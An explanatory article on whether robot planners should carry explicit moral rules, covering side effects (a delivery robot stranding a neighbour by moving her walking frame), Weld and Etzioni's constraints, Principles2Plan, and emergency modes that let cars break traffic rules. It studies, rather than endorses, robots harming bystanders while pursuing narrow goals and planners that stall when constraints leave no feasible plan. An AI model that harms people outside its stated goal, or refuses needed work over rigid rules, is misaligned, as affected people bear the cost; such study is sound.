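# Robot ethics in human environments: should planners carry explicit moral rules?

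## What a robot planner does and what its goal leaves out

Robot ethics covers how robots ought to treat people and who is responsible for what robots do. Within it, machine ethics researchers try to build acceptable conduct into a machine's own decisions. The subject became practical once robots such as hospital couriers, household helpers and driverless cars began to work outside fenced-off factory cells, among people who had never asked for them. In many of these robots, software called a planner chooses a sequence of actions or a path that is predicted to reach a goal.

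Walker, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Desiderata for Planning Systems in General-Purpose Service Robots*, give the example of a user asking a robot to grab a fruit from the kitchen. The planner uses what the robot knows about the home's layout and the kitchen's contents to work out a preliminary plan, and the rest of the robot carries it out. If an action fails, the robot may look for the cause or suggest another goal.

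### The parts of a planning problem

A planner needs a model of the robot's surroundings that lists the facts that may or may not hold ("the door is open", "the parcel is in the lift") and the actions available to the robot. A state specifies whether each fact holds. In STRIPS, a standard notation that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues use in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), every action has three lists: the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Facts on neither of the last two lists stay the same.

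The planner also receives a starting state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where the goal holds. There are usually many plans, so engineers add a cost function, a formula that gives each plan a number the planner tries to minimize. The number may stand for seconds, energy, money or some mixture. The planner returns a list of actions for the robot to execute. A car's planner works with positions and speeds instead of true-or-false facts, but it has the same parts.

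Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel from the lift to flat 9 of an apartment building. A neighbour's walking frame stands in the narrow corridor outside flat 7. The neighbour, who cannot walk without it, is indoors. The robot has three plans that reach the goal.

| Plan | Time | The walking frame |
|---|---|---|
| Push the frame to the far end of the corridor and deliver | 60 seconds | Ends up out of the neighbour's reach |
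| Push the frame away, deliver, bring the frame back | 85 seconds | Gone for a while, then back |
| Go round by the other corridor | 90 seconds | Stays outside flat 7 |

If the goal is "parcel at flat 9" and the planner minimises time, it returns the first plan, and the neighbour later opens the door and cannot leave the flat.

The software has not malfunctioned. The sensors located the frame, the model correctly predicted that it would roll, and the search found the lowest-cost plan that ends with the goal satisfied. The neighbour's need for the frame is not part of the goal or the cost. However great that need became, for instance if there were a fire in flat 7, the planner would still be comparing costs of 60, 85 and 90.

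*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because it is rewarded only for moving the box. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". The robot can then choose a major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the room contains many other things that nobody thought of.

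Ordinary testing tends to miss such faults. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that side effects often damage the surroundings without preventing the robot from completing its task, and that designers find them hard to identify in advance. The delivery robot would pass any test that measured only whether and how fast the parcel arrived.

Sometimes the model itself omits relevant facts. Klassen and colleagues note that people typically build planning models by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent a side effect. The delivery robot's model has to include the frame's position because the frame is an obstacle. It need not include who owns the frame or what the owner uses it for, and if it leaves those facts out, no formula can refer to them.

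Klassen and colleagues treat any change that the goal did not prescribe as a side effect, and prefer plans that leave other agents able to reach their own goals. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which animals then cannot cross. The direct route cuts a beaver and a raccoon off from all three places they might want to reach, while a route on which the truck stops to clean some squares cuts off only one. This is an improvement, and it requires no specific rule about beavers. But the approach measures damage by what is true, or still achievable, after the plan has finished. A robot that frightened the neighbour or lied to her, but left every object in its place, would get a perfect score unless the model included fear or false belief.

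### Constraints, and Weld and Etzioni's proposal

Engineers can also add a missing consideration by hand. A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. If the frame must stay outside flat 7 at all times, only the 90-second plan is acceptable. If the other corridor is closed, no plan meets all the hard constraints, and the problem is infeasible. A soft constraint is a condition that a plan may break at a stated penalty.

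The planner's choice then depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Suppose leaving the frame out of reach adds 28 seconds to a plan's total. The first plan now comes to 88 seconds, and the planner picks the second, at 85. In a building with a longer corridor, bringing the frame back raises the second plan to 105 seconds. The planner then picks the first plan, at 88, over the detour, at 90, and the neighbour is stranded again, even though the penalty is the same and leaving the frame out of reach is just as wrong.

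In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) match hard constraints to what moral philosophy calls absolute duties, which nothing may override, and soft constraints to prima facie duties, which bind unless something more important outweighs them. They caution that a robot built this way behaves inoffensively only in the kinds of situations its designers foresaw.

The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni raised the problem for planners in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), which takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The paper opens with a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another example, a software agent follows an order to free up disk space by deleting irreplaceable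 files that nobody had backed up.

Weld and Etzioni proposed two constraints. Under `dont-disturb(C)`, if a condition C held at the start, it must still hold after every action. Under `restore(C)`, it only has to hold again at the end, so the robot may make a mess on the way if it cleans up. A `dont-disturb` constraint overrides the user's goal, so the agent should refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete valuable files. A `restore` constraint gives way to the goal. In the corridor, `dont-disturb` would require the robot to take the other route, while `restore` would require it to bring the frame back if it could, but to deliver the parcel in any case.

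Neither constraint requires C to be true. The robot must only avoid *new* violations, so files that were already exposed when it started don't count. Any set of `dont-disturb` constraints is therefore consistent, even one built from a contradiction, since a robot that changes nothing satisfies them all. Later planners use a stricter form. The "avoid conditions" in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz and colleagues, 2022) must be false throughout the plan, so no plan is valid if one is already true at the start.

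To enforce `dont-disturb`, the planner tests each action before adding it to a plan. Take the constraint that every file must either exist or have a copy on tape, and an action that deletes a paper with no copy. The planner has four possible responses:

- Disavow the effect, if it was already true at the start. It was not, because the file exists.
- Confront it, if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false. Deletion has no such condition.
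- Evade it, by making another part of the constraint true. The agent can copy the file to tape first.
- Refuse the action and search for another way to the goal.

Weld and Etzioni chose constraints over a full scale of better and worse outcomes mainly to save computing time. A planner looking for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan, whereas theirs stops at the first that reaches the goal within the constraints. They acknowledged that their clean-up method plans for the goal first and tidiness second, so it can make a mess that it cannot undo even when a clean route existed. A delivery robot that can push but not pull would do this with the frame. Their formal guarantees assume that the robot has all the relevant information about the starting state and that nothing else moves, which is not true of a corridor with people in it. They also set aside most of Asimov's clause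 about inaction, because a robot that had to prevent all harm might neglect useful work and spend its time looking for dangers. They left open whether a planner could handle trade-offs without the heavy computation they had avoided.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel observe in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019) that a description of states, actions and a goal is enough to predict what a plan will do, but not to judge it morally. They therefore add a function that gives every action and every fact a moral value, negative for bad and positive for good. Different ethical principles use these values differently. Suppose the modeller marks "moving someone's walking frame without asking" as bad in itself. The paper's deontological principle permits a plan only if none of its actions is bad, so it rules out the 85-second plan even though the robot returns the frame. The utilitarian principle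 considers only whether the final state is among the best reachable, so it permits both the 85-second plan and the detour. The mathematics defines both principles clearly but does not settle which one the robot should follow.

### Safety, law and ethics

Engineers already write many rules into robots. Most are safety rules, which limit the risk of injury or damage, for example by making the robot keep a certain distance from people or stop on contact. Legal rules come from a legislature, regulator or court, and breaking them can bring a penalty. An explicit moral rule is a written rule, open to inspection, that forbids, requires or ranks plans for ethical reasons, such as honesty, fairness or respect for another person's choices. The three kinds overlap heavily, but a moral rule could forbid pushing the walking frame away even though no rule about speed or distance does and the push injures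 no one.

Walker and colleagues list safety and ethics as separate requirements for service robots. They also include human patience, along with elevators, among the scarce resources a planner should budget for. Allen and colleagues similarly say that trust in a multipurpose machine requires "something more than traditional product safety".

Legal, moral and safety considerations diverge more sharply in emergencies. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes a design in which a vehicle's role determines how heavily each broken rule counts against it, so that an ambulance carrying a patient in mortal danger may run a red light. Many traffic codes exempt ambulances. Where they don't, the law requires the ambulance to stop, but the patient's need is a moral reason to go. Going is safe enough if the junction is empty but not if a cyclist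 is crossing, however ill the patient is. An ordinary car with an urgent passenger, an example in *Principles2Plan* by Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025), faces the same conflict.

### Where the ethics can sit

A robot can behave well without any moral rule inside it. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes machines like this from ones that reason about ethics. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad consequences, as a watch does when it helps its owner arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. For example, a cash machine is designed to pay out the right amount, though nothing in it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information, apply general principles to varied situations and work out a reasonable resolution when those principles conflict. Full ethical agents,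 such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness and free will.

A delivery robot too weak to push anything would be an implicit ethical agent with respect to walking frames. Weld and Etzioni's planner is harder to classify. It reasons with written rules that anyone can inspect, but it resolves conflicts by a ranking fixed in advance, which falls short of what Moor requires of an explicit agent. Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit agents because full ones were too ambitious and stopping at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". That last judgement is open to dispute, since implicit honesty is enough for a cash machine.

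A second classification, which goes back to *Artificial Morality* by Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), sorts methods by how the machine acquires its ethics. In top-down methods, people state the principles or rules and the machine applies them. In bottom-up methods, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples. The survey by Zhong and colleagues finds that people can trace why a logic-based top-down system made a choice, but they must encode all the relevant information by hand, and few such systems have dealt with real situations in full. Learned behaviour copes better with new cases, but the decisions depend on the data and are hard to inspect.

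Hybrid methods combine the two. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) starts with an agent that learns by trial and reward, and adds rules that derive moral obligations from the facts of a situation. The rules are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless something overrides them, and the agent may have a priority order for cases where it cannot meet two obligations at once. The borders between the classes are loose, according to the survey, and researchers can disagree about whether a system is bottom-up or hybrid.

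Zhong, Song and Pagnucco wrote in December 2025 that existing planning tools offer little support for ethics. Some philosophers think trying to compute ethics is misguided. So one question is whether engineers should write moral considerations into the planner at all, or rely on careful design, training and human supervision. The other is how a robot that already has rules should treat exceptions to them. Suppose the parcel for flat 9 contains an inhaler, the person inside is struggling to breathe, and the other corridor is locked. With a hard constraint on the walking frame, the planner finds no feasible plan, and the robot stays at the lift.

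## A car takes a forbidden shortcut to the hospital

A self-driving car is taking a passenger to hospital, and the quickest route is a road it isn't authorised to use. Zhong and colleagues use this case to introduce Principles2Plan, their prototype for bringing ethical principles into a planner. They write that a passenger's need for urgent medical attention may justify the shortcut, but that on a leisure trip it may be better to follow the ordinary traffic rules and avoid unnecessary risk. Beneficence, the principle of doing good and preventing harm, applies to both trips but leads to a different route on each.

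A hard constraint against using the road would rightly block the leisure trip, but it would also block the patient's trip to the hospital. Without the constraint, every passenger in a hurry could use the road. The engineer needs a rule with exceptions, and most of the difficulty is in specifying them.

### A forerunner with a toll barrier

*Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020) describes an earlier version of the trip, in which a car must get its passengers from home to hospital as fast as possible, by either a slow side road or a toll highway. (ASP is answer set programming, a kind of logic programming suited to hard search problems.) At the toll the car must present an identity, and it gets a fine if it presents its own but not if it presents a false one. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how desirable it is: 10 for reaching the hospital,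 5 for using the highway, −6 for a fine and −2 for a lie.

Lying at the toll has a total utility of 13, taking the side road 10 and paying the fine 9, so on utilities alone the car should lie. But the model also contains a norm that prohibits lying, which rules out the first plan and leaves the side road as the best option. The lie already had a negative utility, but it was too small to change the choice. A utility of −5.5 for the lie would also have put the side road ahead, by 10 to 9.5. However, if the highway were faster and its utility rose above 5.5, lying would come out ahead again, whereas the norm rules out lying however fast the highway is.

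In the short paper that accompanies the example, Jedwabny and colleagues define an action as permitted if no other action possible at that moment has better consequences. This test covers only the next step. When the car leaves the house, heading for the side road or the toll scores 0 either way, so the test permits both. A car that has gone to the toll and may not lie can only pay the fine, and it finishes with a score of 9 when 10 was possible. A planner that compares whole plans avoids this mistake.

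Jedwabny and colleagues also observe that most methods in this field essentially translate ethical constraints into utilities or preferences, which planners could already handle. They hypothesize that a critical need for explanation sets ethical planning apart. A person whom the car has endangered or deceived is owed a reason, whereas a passenger may not care why it took one lawful street rather than another.

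*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) introduced ethical rules, a way to write such reasons down as preferences among morally charged features of a plan. Modellers can use these rules to represent various ethical theories and combine their strengths. Software then converts the rules into soft goals, which a planner tries to achieve but may give up. Martin Jedwabny's 2022 doctoral thesis introduced PDDL-Ethical, which adds ethical constructs to PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. Principles2Plan builds on PDDL-Ethical.

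### From a principle to a plan

Writing ethical rules by hand is laborious, and a rule written for one setting may not suit another. Principles2Plan has a large language model write the first draft and a person correct it. The user works through four pages on a screen:

1. On the input page, the user uploads two PDDL files, one describing the available actions and the other the starting state and the goal. The user also describes the initial state, adds any assumptions, names the principles that should apply, such as beneficence or privacy, and chooses a language model.
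2. The model drafts ethical rules in ordinary English and explains why it produced each one. Every rule carries features that count for or against it ethically; dishonesty, for example, is a negative feature. The user adds missing rules, deletes or rewrites bad ones, and gives each feature a significance level from 1 to 5.
3. The language model turns the edited rules into PDDL-Ethical code. The user checks the code against the English version, which stays on the screen beside it.
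4. A program converts the code into plain PDDL, in which the ethical features have become action costs. Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner with no ethical component of its own, then searches for a plan. The last page shows the result next to the plan that the same planner produces from the original files, so that the user can compare them.

For the hospital trip, one rule might attach the negative feature "danger to others" to driving on an unauthorised road. Another might attach the negative feature "neglect" to arriving late with a passenger who needs urgent care. On a leisure trip, no passenger needs urgent care, so only the first rule affects the planner's evaluation.

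The planner assigns a fixed cost to each action, so the cost cannot depend on whether the car is late or the patient is urgent. Modellers commonly get round this by splitting an action into versions. "Arrive at the hospital" becomes "arrive in time" and "arrive late with an urgent patient", each with its own preconditions and cost. Any planner that can add up costs can then use the rules without modification. However, neglecting a patient and burning fuel are now measured on the same scale, so enough of one can outweigh the other.

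Requiring human review also limits when the system is useful. A passenger with chest pain can't wait while an expert checks code, so a car in real use would need the conditional rule in advance, with only the fact "urgent" added at the time of the trip. The expert must also be able to read the code. Zhong and colleagues assume that users have a basic understanding of planning and PDDL, but acknowledge that their intended users, such as specialists in ethically sensitive fields, are unlikely to have it.

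*Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested the underlying method separately, on nine scenarios from three domains. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a language model from January 2025. The generated rules had an average Sentence-BERT similarity of 0.82. Sentence-BERT converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them, so that texts with similar meanings score close to 1. Code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases "with minimal manual edits", so some of the successes needed human help, and more than one case in six still failed.

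Both figures measure how well principles were translated into rules and then into code. Two rules that differ only by a "not" can get a high similarity score, and code that runs perfectly can contain a bad rule. Neither figure measures whether doctors, passengers or people living on the closed road would approve of the plans, or whether a car could carry them out safely. Nine scenarios are also too few to show how the method handles unusual cases, where a hand-written rule is most likely to be missing. Zhong and colleagues call the results "not exceptional" and expect that the prototype may need more human intervention in its current form. Newer language models would probably produce working code more often, but people would still disagree about what the rules should require.

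### The trip in numbers

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Principles2Plan. The lawful route takes 18 minutes and the shortcut takes 10. A plan's total penalty rises by 1 for every minute, by 20 for using the forbidden road, and by 25 for arriving after more than 15 minutes with an urgent patient.

| Trip | Penalty for the road | Cost of the lawful route | Cost of the shortcut | Route chosen |
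|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 20 | 18 | 10 + 20 = 30 | Lawful |
| Urgent | 20 | 18 + 25 = 43 | 10 + 20 = 30 | Shortcut |
| Urgent | 35 | 18 + 25 = 43 | 10 + 35 = 45 | Lawful |

With a road penalty of 20, the car obeys the law on the leisure trip and breaks it in the emergency, as the original example suggests it should. With a penalty of 35, it obeys the law on both trips. The car behaves differently in the second and third rows only because somebody changed the penalty, since the patient's illness and the danger of the road are the same in both.

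On a leisure trip, the shortcut saves 8 minutes, so the car avoids it if the road penalty is above 8. In an emergency, the shortcut also avoids the 25-point penalty for lateness, so the car takes it if the road penalty is below 33. Any road penalty between 8 and 33 therefore gives the intended behaviour on both trips. This range is wide, but it depends on the travel times of these two routes. If a traffic jam stretched the lawful route to 35 minutes, the shortcut would save 25 minutes, and a car with a road penalty of 20 would take the forbidden road even on a leisure trip.

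A person setting significance levels from 1 to 5 can't see this problem. Suppose each level for "danger to others" were worth 7 points. Level 4 would add 28 points and the car would take the shortcut with the urgent patient, but level 5 would add 35 and the car would avoid it. A doctor or ethicist choosing between 4 and 5 could hardly guess that the choice would change the route. The side-by-side display helps, but the user would see a difference only on the leisure trip. Without the rules, a planner that minimised only time would take the shortcut on both trips, so its plan for the emergency would match the one produced with them.

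The lateness penalty also makes the car break the rule only if doing so achieves something. If the shortcut took 16 minutes, the patient would arrive late by either route. The lawful route would total 43 and the shortcut 16 + 20 + 25 = 61, so the car would obey the rule. The sharp deadline gives less sensible results for lawful routes close to 15 minutes. The car would take a lawful route of 15 minutes, which totals 15, but if that route took 16 minutes, its total would jump to 41 and the car would take the shortcut, which totals 30. Few medical conditions get so much worse in a single minute. A penalty that rose gradually with the delay would better reflect the patient's medical risk, but someone would have to justify more numbers.

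### An emergency mode that counts time first

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a planner that tracks time and penalty points separately. The planner is given a list of written policies, each with penalty points for breaking it. In the test case, a small town with fourteen locations, entering a street marked "Do not enter" adds 3 points, rolling over a stop sign adds 2, and speeding adds between 1 and 3 depending on the excess. Time is measured in abstract units: 5 for a stretch of road driven at more than 55 mph, 10 for one driven at 36 to 55 mph, 15 for anything slower and 2 for a stop.

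The planner compares plans in lexicographic order, using the most important measure first and the next one only to break a tie. Penalty comes first and time second in non-emergency mode, and the order is reversed in emergency mode. Given the same request to drive across town, the planner produces very different plans in the two modes.

| Mode | Plan | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency | Lawful route, with a stop for a school bus | 0 | 67 |
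| Emergency | "Do not enter" street, speeds up to 85 mph | 15 | 30 |

The 15 points consist of 3 for entering the forbidden street and 3 for speeding on each of the trip's four stretches. The planner's output lists each offence with its time step and the policy it breaks, which is the sort of record an investigator would want.

With a strict order, nobody has to decide how many minutes an offence is worth, but the planner also ignores proportion. On the hospital trip, emergency mode would choose the 10-minute shortcut whether the road penalty were 20, 35 or 1,000, and would do so even to save a single minute. Non-emergency mode would never use the forbidden road, even if the lawful route took three hours. The scoring bands also treat some very different speeds as equal. On a stretch with a 45 mph limit, the emergency plan has the car doing 85 mph, although 65 mph would have taken the same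 5 time units and drawn the same 3 points on the published scales. The top band of each scale is open-ended, so the model doesn't favour the slower speed.

The 1-to-3 penalty scale gives too little weight to the safety of people on a crossing. Under the initial scheme, failing to stop for them carries a penalty of 3 points, the same as driving 20 mph over the limit on an empty road. In emergency mode the car would not stop at all, because stopping takes 2 units of time and time comes first. Tummala and Inclezan hold that avoiding harm to humans should be "of utmost importance", so they raise the penalty for breaking rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses to a high value, and suggest 50. That is more than the total for sixteen 3-point offences, so a non-emergency planner would not endanger a pedestrian to avoid a few minor infractions.

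In emergency mode, however, the planner would still rank plans by time before penalty points, even with a 50-point penalty. Protection there comes from a hard constraint that rejects every plan containing a high-penalty offence, and the number 50 serves mainly to mark the policies that the constraint covers. In one experimental scenario, the car has to pass a junction where people are crossing. Under the new planner, it stops at the junction before driving on. Under an earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan, which in its "risky" mode ignored policies and looked for the plan with the fewest steps, it drives straight through.

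The improvement is real but limited, because protecting a category of rules only helps with the dangers those rules cover. In the new planner's version of the trip, the car approaches the junction at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone. A real car needs around a hundred metres to stop from that speed, and the people crossing couldn't know that it was going to stop. The policy on pedestrians requires the car to stop when they are crossing. Speeding towards them falls under a different policy, at 3 points, which hardly matter in an emergency.

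Tummala and Inclezan also outline a mode that suits the hospital trip better. The planner receives an upper limit on total time and minimises the penalty within it, so the car breaks rules only as far as it must to arrive in time. With a limit of 15 minutes, the 18-minute lawful route is too slow and the car takes the shortcut. If the lawful route took 14 minutes, the car would obey the law, even though the shortcut would be faster. The limit is a hard constraint, though, so if every route took more than 15 minutes, no plan would satisfy it and the car would need an instruction for that case.

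These tests all used a toy town. An improved version of the program took about 3 to 6 seconds to find a plan, and in earlier tests the search was slower when there were more speeds to choose from. That delay is tolerable for choosing a route but far too long for reacting to someone who steps off the kerb. The penalty values are also illustrative, and Tummala and Inclezan want experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set them.

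### Conditions for breaking the rule

A low total cost justifies breaking a rule only if the car had the right plans to choose from and the costs included everyone affected.

The planner's model contains two roads but no option to call an ambulance, which may be a lawful way to get treatment sooner. Paramedics start treating a patient when they arrive, but the 25-point penalty in the example depends on when the car reaches the hospital, so the formula would not count treatment on the way. An ambulance also has legal priority on the road. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark that tests driving systems on combinations of traffic rules, includes the requirement in Article 53 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law that other vehicles and pedestrians yield to vehicles on emergency duty. An ambulance uses its lights and siren to signal that they should yield. An ordinary car on a closed road has no legal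 priority, siren or emergency lights, so the same manoeuvre is more dangerous.

Driving to the hospital can be faster than waiting for an ambulance. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi on her way to a San Francisco hospital. Waymo's support staff noticed "unusual activity", called the rider and alerted 911, but the taxi reached the hospital before emergency services reached the taxi. A planner should therefore compare the expected time to treatment for each option, including driving to meet the ambulance, and break a traffic rule only if no lawful option is good enough.

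The gain also has to be proportionate to the danger. Suppose that arriving 8 minutes earlier lowers a heart patient's risk of death by 1 in 100, and that using the empty closed road raises someone else's by 1 in 100,000. Most people would accept that exchange. A patient with a broken wrist may be in great pain, but arriving 8 minutes earlier will make almost no difference to the outcome, so it is hard to justify putting a stranger at even a small risk of death. The risk on the road also varies. If a school lets out onto it at half past three, the danger multiplies, but the penalty in the formula stays at 20, which reflects the seriousness of the offence on an average day. To account for the actual danger, the planner needs an estimate of who is on the road and how fast the car will be going.

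The patient gets all the benefit of the shortcut and may gladly accept some danger in return, but a child playing on the closed road has not agreed to any risk. In an interview study, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts discussed whether an automated vehicle should overtake a cyclist when doing so might violate traffic rules. They generally agreed that strict obedience should not override safety and traffic efficiency, and they often regarded a violation as acceptable when it led to better outcomes for all road users. The hospital shortcut does not meet that standard, because it makes one person much better off and several others slightly worse off. Defending it requires a stronger claim than the experts made about the cyclist, namely that a large enough need can justify imposing small risks on strangers, as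 the law already assumes for ambulances.

The strangers put at risk by a forbidden shortcut may include other patients, since roads near hospitals are often closed to ordinary traffic so that ambulances can get through. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) presents a fictional teaching case in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. On a rainy evening, an elderly patient recovering from surgery orders the car at a hospital's main entrance, a congested emergency zone where stopping is restricted. The car first selects a pickup bay round the corner, but when the patient tells the app that this is inconvenient, it drives to the entrance. An ambulance arrives at the same moment with its lights flashing but its siren off, as its driver's instructions require there. The robotaxi blocks its way for two minutes before a remote operator moves it. The patient's request was reasonable, and the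 patient had no reason to suspect that granting it could delay somebody in a worse condition.

A similar problem has occurred on a real road, though the car was not taking a shortcut. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a survey of how driverless cars deal with people, describes a car in Austin, Texas, that reportedly stalled in the middle of the road and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The crew was responding to a shooting that left three people dead and fourteen in hospital. First responders had to steer the car away by hand. The cost formula for the hospital trip has a term for the patient in the car but none for a patient in the vehicle behind it, so the planner will treat an ambulance lane like any other closed road until an engineer adds the missing term.

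### Whether the emergency is real

Both planning systems take the urgency as given. In Principles2Plan, the user describes the situation. In Tummala and Inclezan's framework, whoever controls the agent switches on emergency mode by adding a single fact, `emergency`. The moral difference between the two trips depends entirely on this input, which neither system can check.

The example can show how sure the car should be of the passenger's need before it takes the shortcut. Let q be the probability that the need is urgent. The lawful route has an expected cost of 18 + 25q, because the lateness penalty applies only if the need is real. The shortcut has a cost of 30 in either case, so it is the better choice when q is above 0.48. If the road penalty were 30, q would have to be above 0.88. The car should therefore have better evidence of urgent need before it takes a more dangerous road, which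 agrees with common sense.

Passengers' own statements are weak evidence when they can gain by lying. If pressing a "medical emergency" button saved 8 minutes, people late for a flight would soon press it. The operator could fine them or close their accounts afterwards, but the people on the closed road would already have borne the risk. An honest passenger can also be wrong, since chest pain may be a heart attack or indigestion.

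Cameras cannot always show whether a passenger needs medical help. Carlson and Lung (2026), in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*, report that remote assistants try to wake silent passengers through the car's speakers and check on them with interior cameras. If nobody responds, company protocols often require a call to 911, and first responders have to assume the worst. Austin recorded 99 such calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months of service there. One passenger in Los Angeles slept for nearly an hour after a six-minute trip had ended, until firefighters opened the door. A human assistant with a live view of the cabin could not tell sleep from collapse confidently enough to leave the passenger alone. In the San Francisco birth, the staff did spot a real emergency, but Waymo declined to explain how the vehicle detected that something was wrong.

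A car should need stronger evidence of an emergency to drive down a closed road than to call paramedics, because a false alarm on the closed road endangers bystanders, while paramedics called to a sleeping passenger lose time. An emergency dispatcher can provide such evidence by asking the passenger the usual medical questions. The dispatcher also knows where the nearest ambulance is, and so can judge both the urgency and the alternatives. The call uses up some of the 8 minutes, but the car can keep driving along the lawful route during it.

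### One policy for a whole fleet

Some people would rather have no exceptions. Németh, in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, derives a control concept from principles of Protestant ethics and aims to improve trust in the vehicle through clear rules. The case for predictability is stronger for a fleet than for a single driver. A company that programs an exception applies it to every car and every passenger, including those who have learned what to say to trigger it, whereas a parent who drives a choking child down a closed road makes a single decision about one child. In a hypothetical fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day, if one passenger in 1,000 claims an emergency and one claim in five is genuine, the cars will use forbidden roads 100 times a day, 80 of them without a real emergency. People who live on those roads would learn that they can't rely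 on the closures.

A simple prohibition is also easier to test and enforce. Inspectors can check whether a car ever enters a closed road. To check whether it entered only for good reasons, they need to know the passenger's medical state, the positions of the ambulances and the car's estimate of the risk on every trip.

A policy can be predictable and still contain exceptions if the operator states them in advance. Traffic law works this way. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that stores a traffic rule together with the conditions that override it. When a car makes a normally illegal manoeuvre to avoid an accident, the system logs that the manoeuvre was permissible under an emergency exception. Regulators could read the exceptions before the cars entered service and use the logs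 to check whether the cars had kept to them.

An exception of this kind differs from a small penalty, even though the car might drive identically under both. In Tummala and Inclezan's framework, the ban on entering a "Do not enter" street is a strict rule, so nothing suspends it. The emergency car still enters, and the planner records a violation and 3 points. Under a written exception, the ban would not apply to that trip, and the planner would record no violation. When the company sets a penalty, it decides how much an offence matters to it, and the people on the closed road get no chance to object beforehand. A written exception gives them that chance because somebody has publicly decided when the act is acceptable.

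The reply works better for some exceptions than for others. Both the car and bystanders can usually detect the obstacle or imminent collision that would trigger an exception, but bystanders can't see that a passenger is having a heart attack. Publishing the exception also doesn't warn a pedestrian that a car is coming now. A fleet operator that wanted a medical exception could reduce both problems by requiring a dispatcher's confirmation and limiting the car to a speed at which it can stop for anyone on the road. In the example, the shortcut could take up to 5 minutes longer at that speed and still get the patient to hospital within 15 minutes.

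## A car crosses a double yellow line to pass an obstacle

Suppose a driverless car on a two-lane road comes up behind a van blocking its lane. Everyone on the street can see the van, unlike a passenger's medical emergency. A double yellow line, which drivers in the United States may not normally cross from either side, separates the car from the oncoming lane on its left, and there is a shoulder on its right. The car can brake and wait, cross the line to pass, or use the shoulder.

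In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University, and Sarah Thornton, then a doctoral student there, use the choice of whether to cross a double yellow line to show how engineers can express moral principles in control theory, the mathematics of guiding a machine towards a goal. Thornton has since tested such controllers on a real car, and Gerdes has adopted a stricter view of traffic law. Researchers in Delft have also applied adjustable penalties to the problem of overtaking a cyclist.

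### Costs and constraints as moral theories

The method they start from is optimal control, which engineers originally developed for rockets. The controller picks the commands that minimise a cost function. For a car that should follow a path and steer smoothly, Gerdes and Thornton use this cost:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The controller predicts the car's position at N future moments. At moment i, e(i) is the predicted distance between the car and its intended path, normally the middle of the lane. Squaring this distance makes one large error count for more than several small ones. The steering angle at moment j is δ(j), and the second sum adds up how much this angle changes from each moment to the next. The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each sum matters.

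In an illustrative example, the planner compares two ways round the van, each predicted at five moments. A sharp swerve takes the car 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0 metres from its path. The squared distances add up to 17, and the steering moves by 20 degrees in all. A gentler swerve starts earlier, with distances of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 metres. Its squared distances add up to 19, but the steering moves by only 12 degrees. If C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 0.1, the sharp swerve has the lower weighted total, 19 against 20.2, so the car swerves sharply. If C₂ is 1 instead, the gentler swerve has the lower total, 31 against 37, so the car takes that one.

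Gerdes and Thornton match cost functions to consequentialism because a controller that compares predicted costs evaluates actions by their results. Like Allen and colleagues, they match hard constraints to the absolute duties of deontological ethics. If a constraint limits the car to paths that touch no pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle, no gain in comfort or saving in time can make up for a collision. Gerdes and Thornton also connect the choice of weights to virtue ethics, which is concerned with how someone of good character would act. An automated taxi might put more weight on its passengers' comfort, and an automated ambulance might keep a wider distance from pedestrians.

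They doubt that a single cost function could capture all of a car's ethics. It would have to assign a value to every injury and predict every crash, using sensors that may not even show which way a pedestrian is facing. Even accurate values could have perverse effects. In an example they take from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. This penalises people for wearing helmets.

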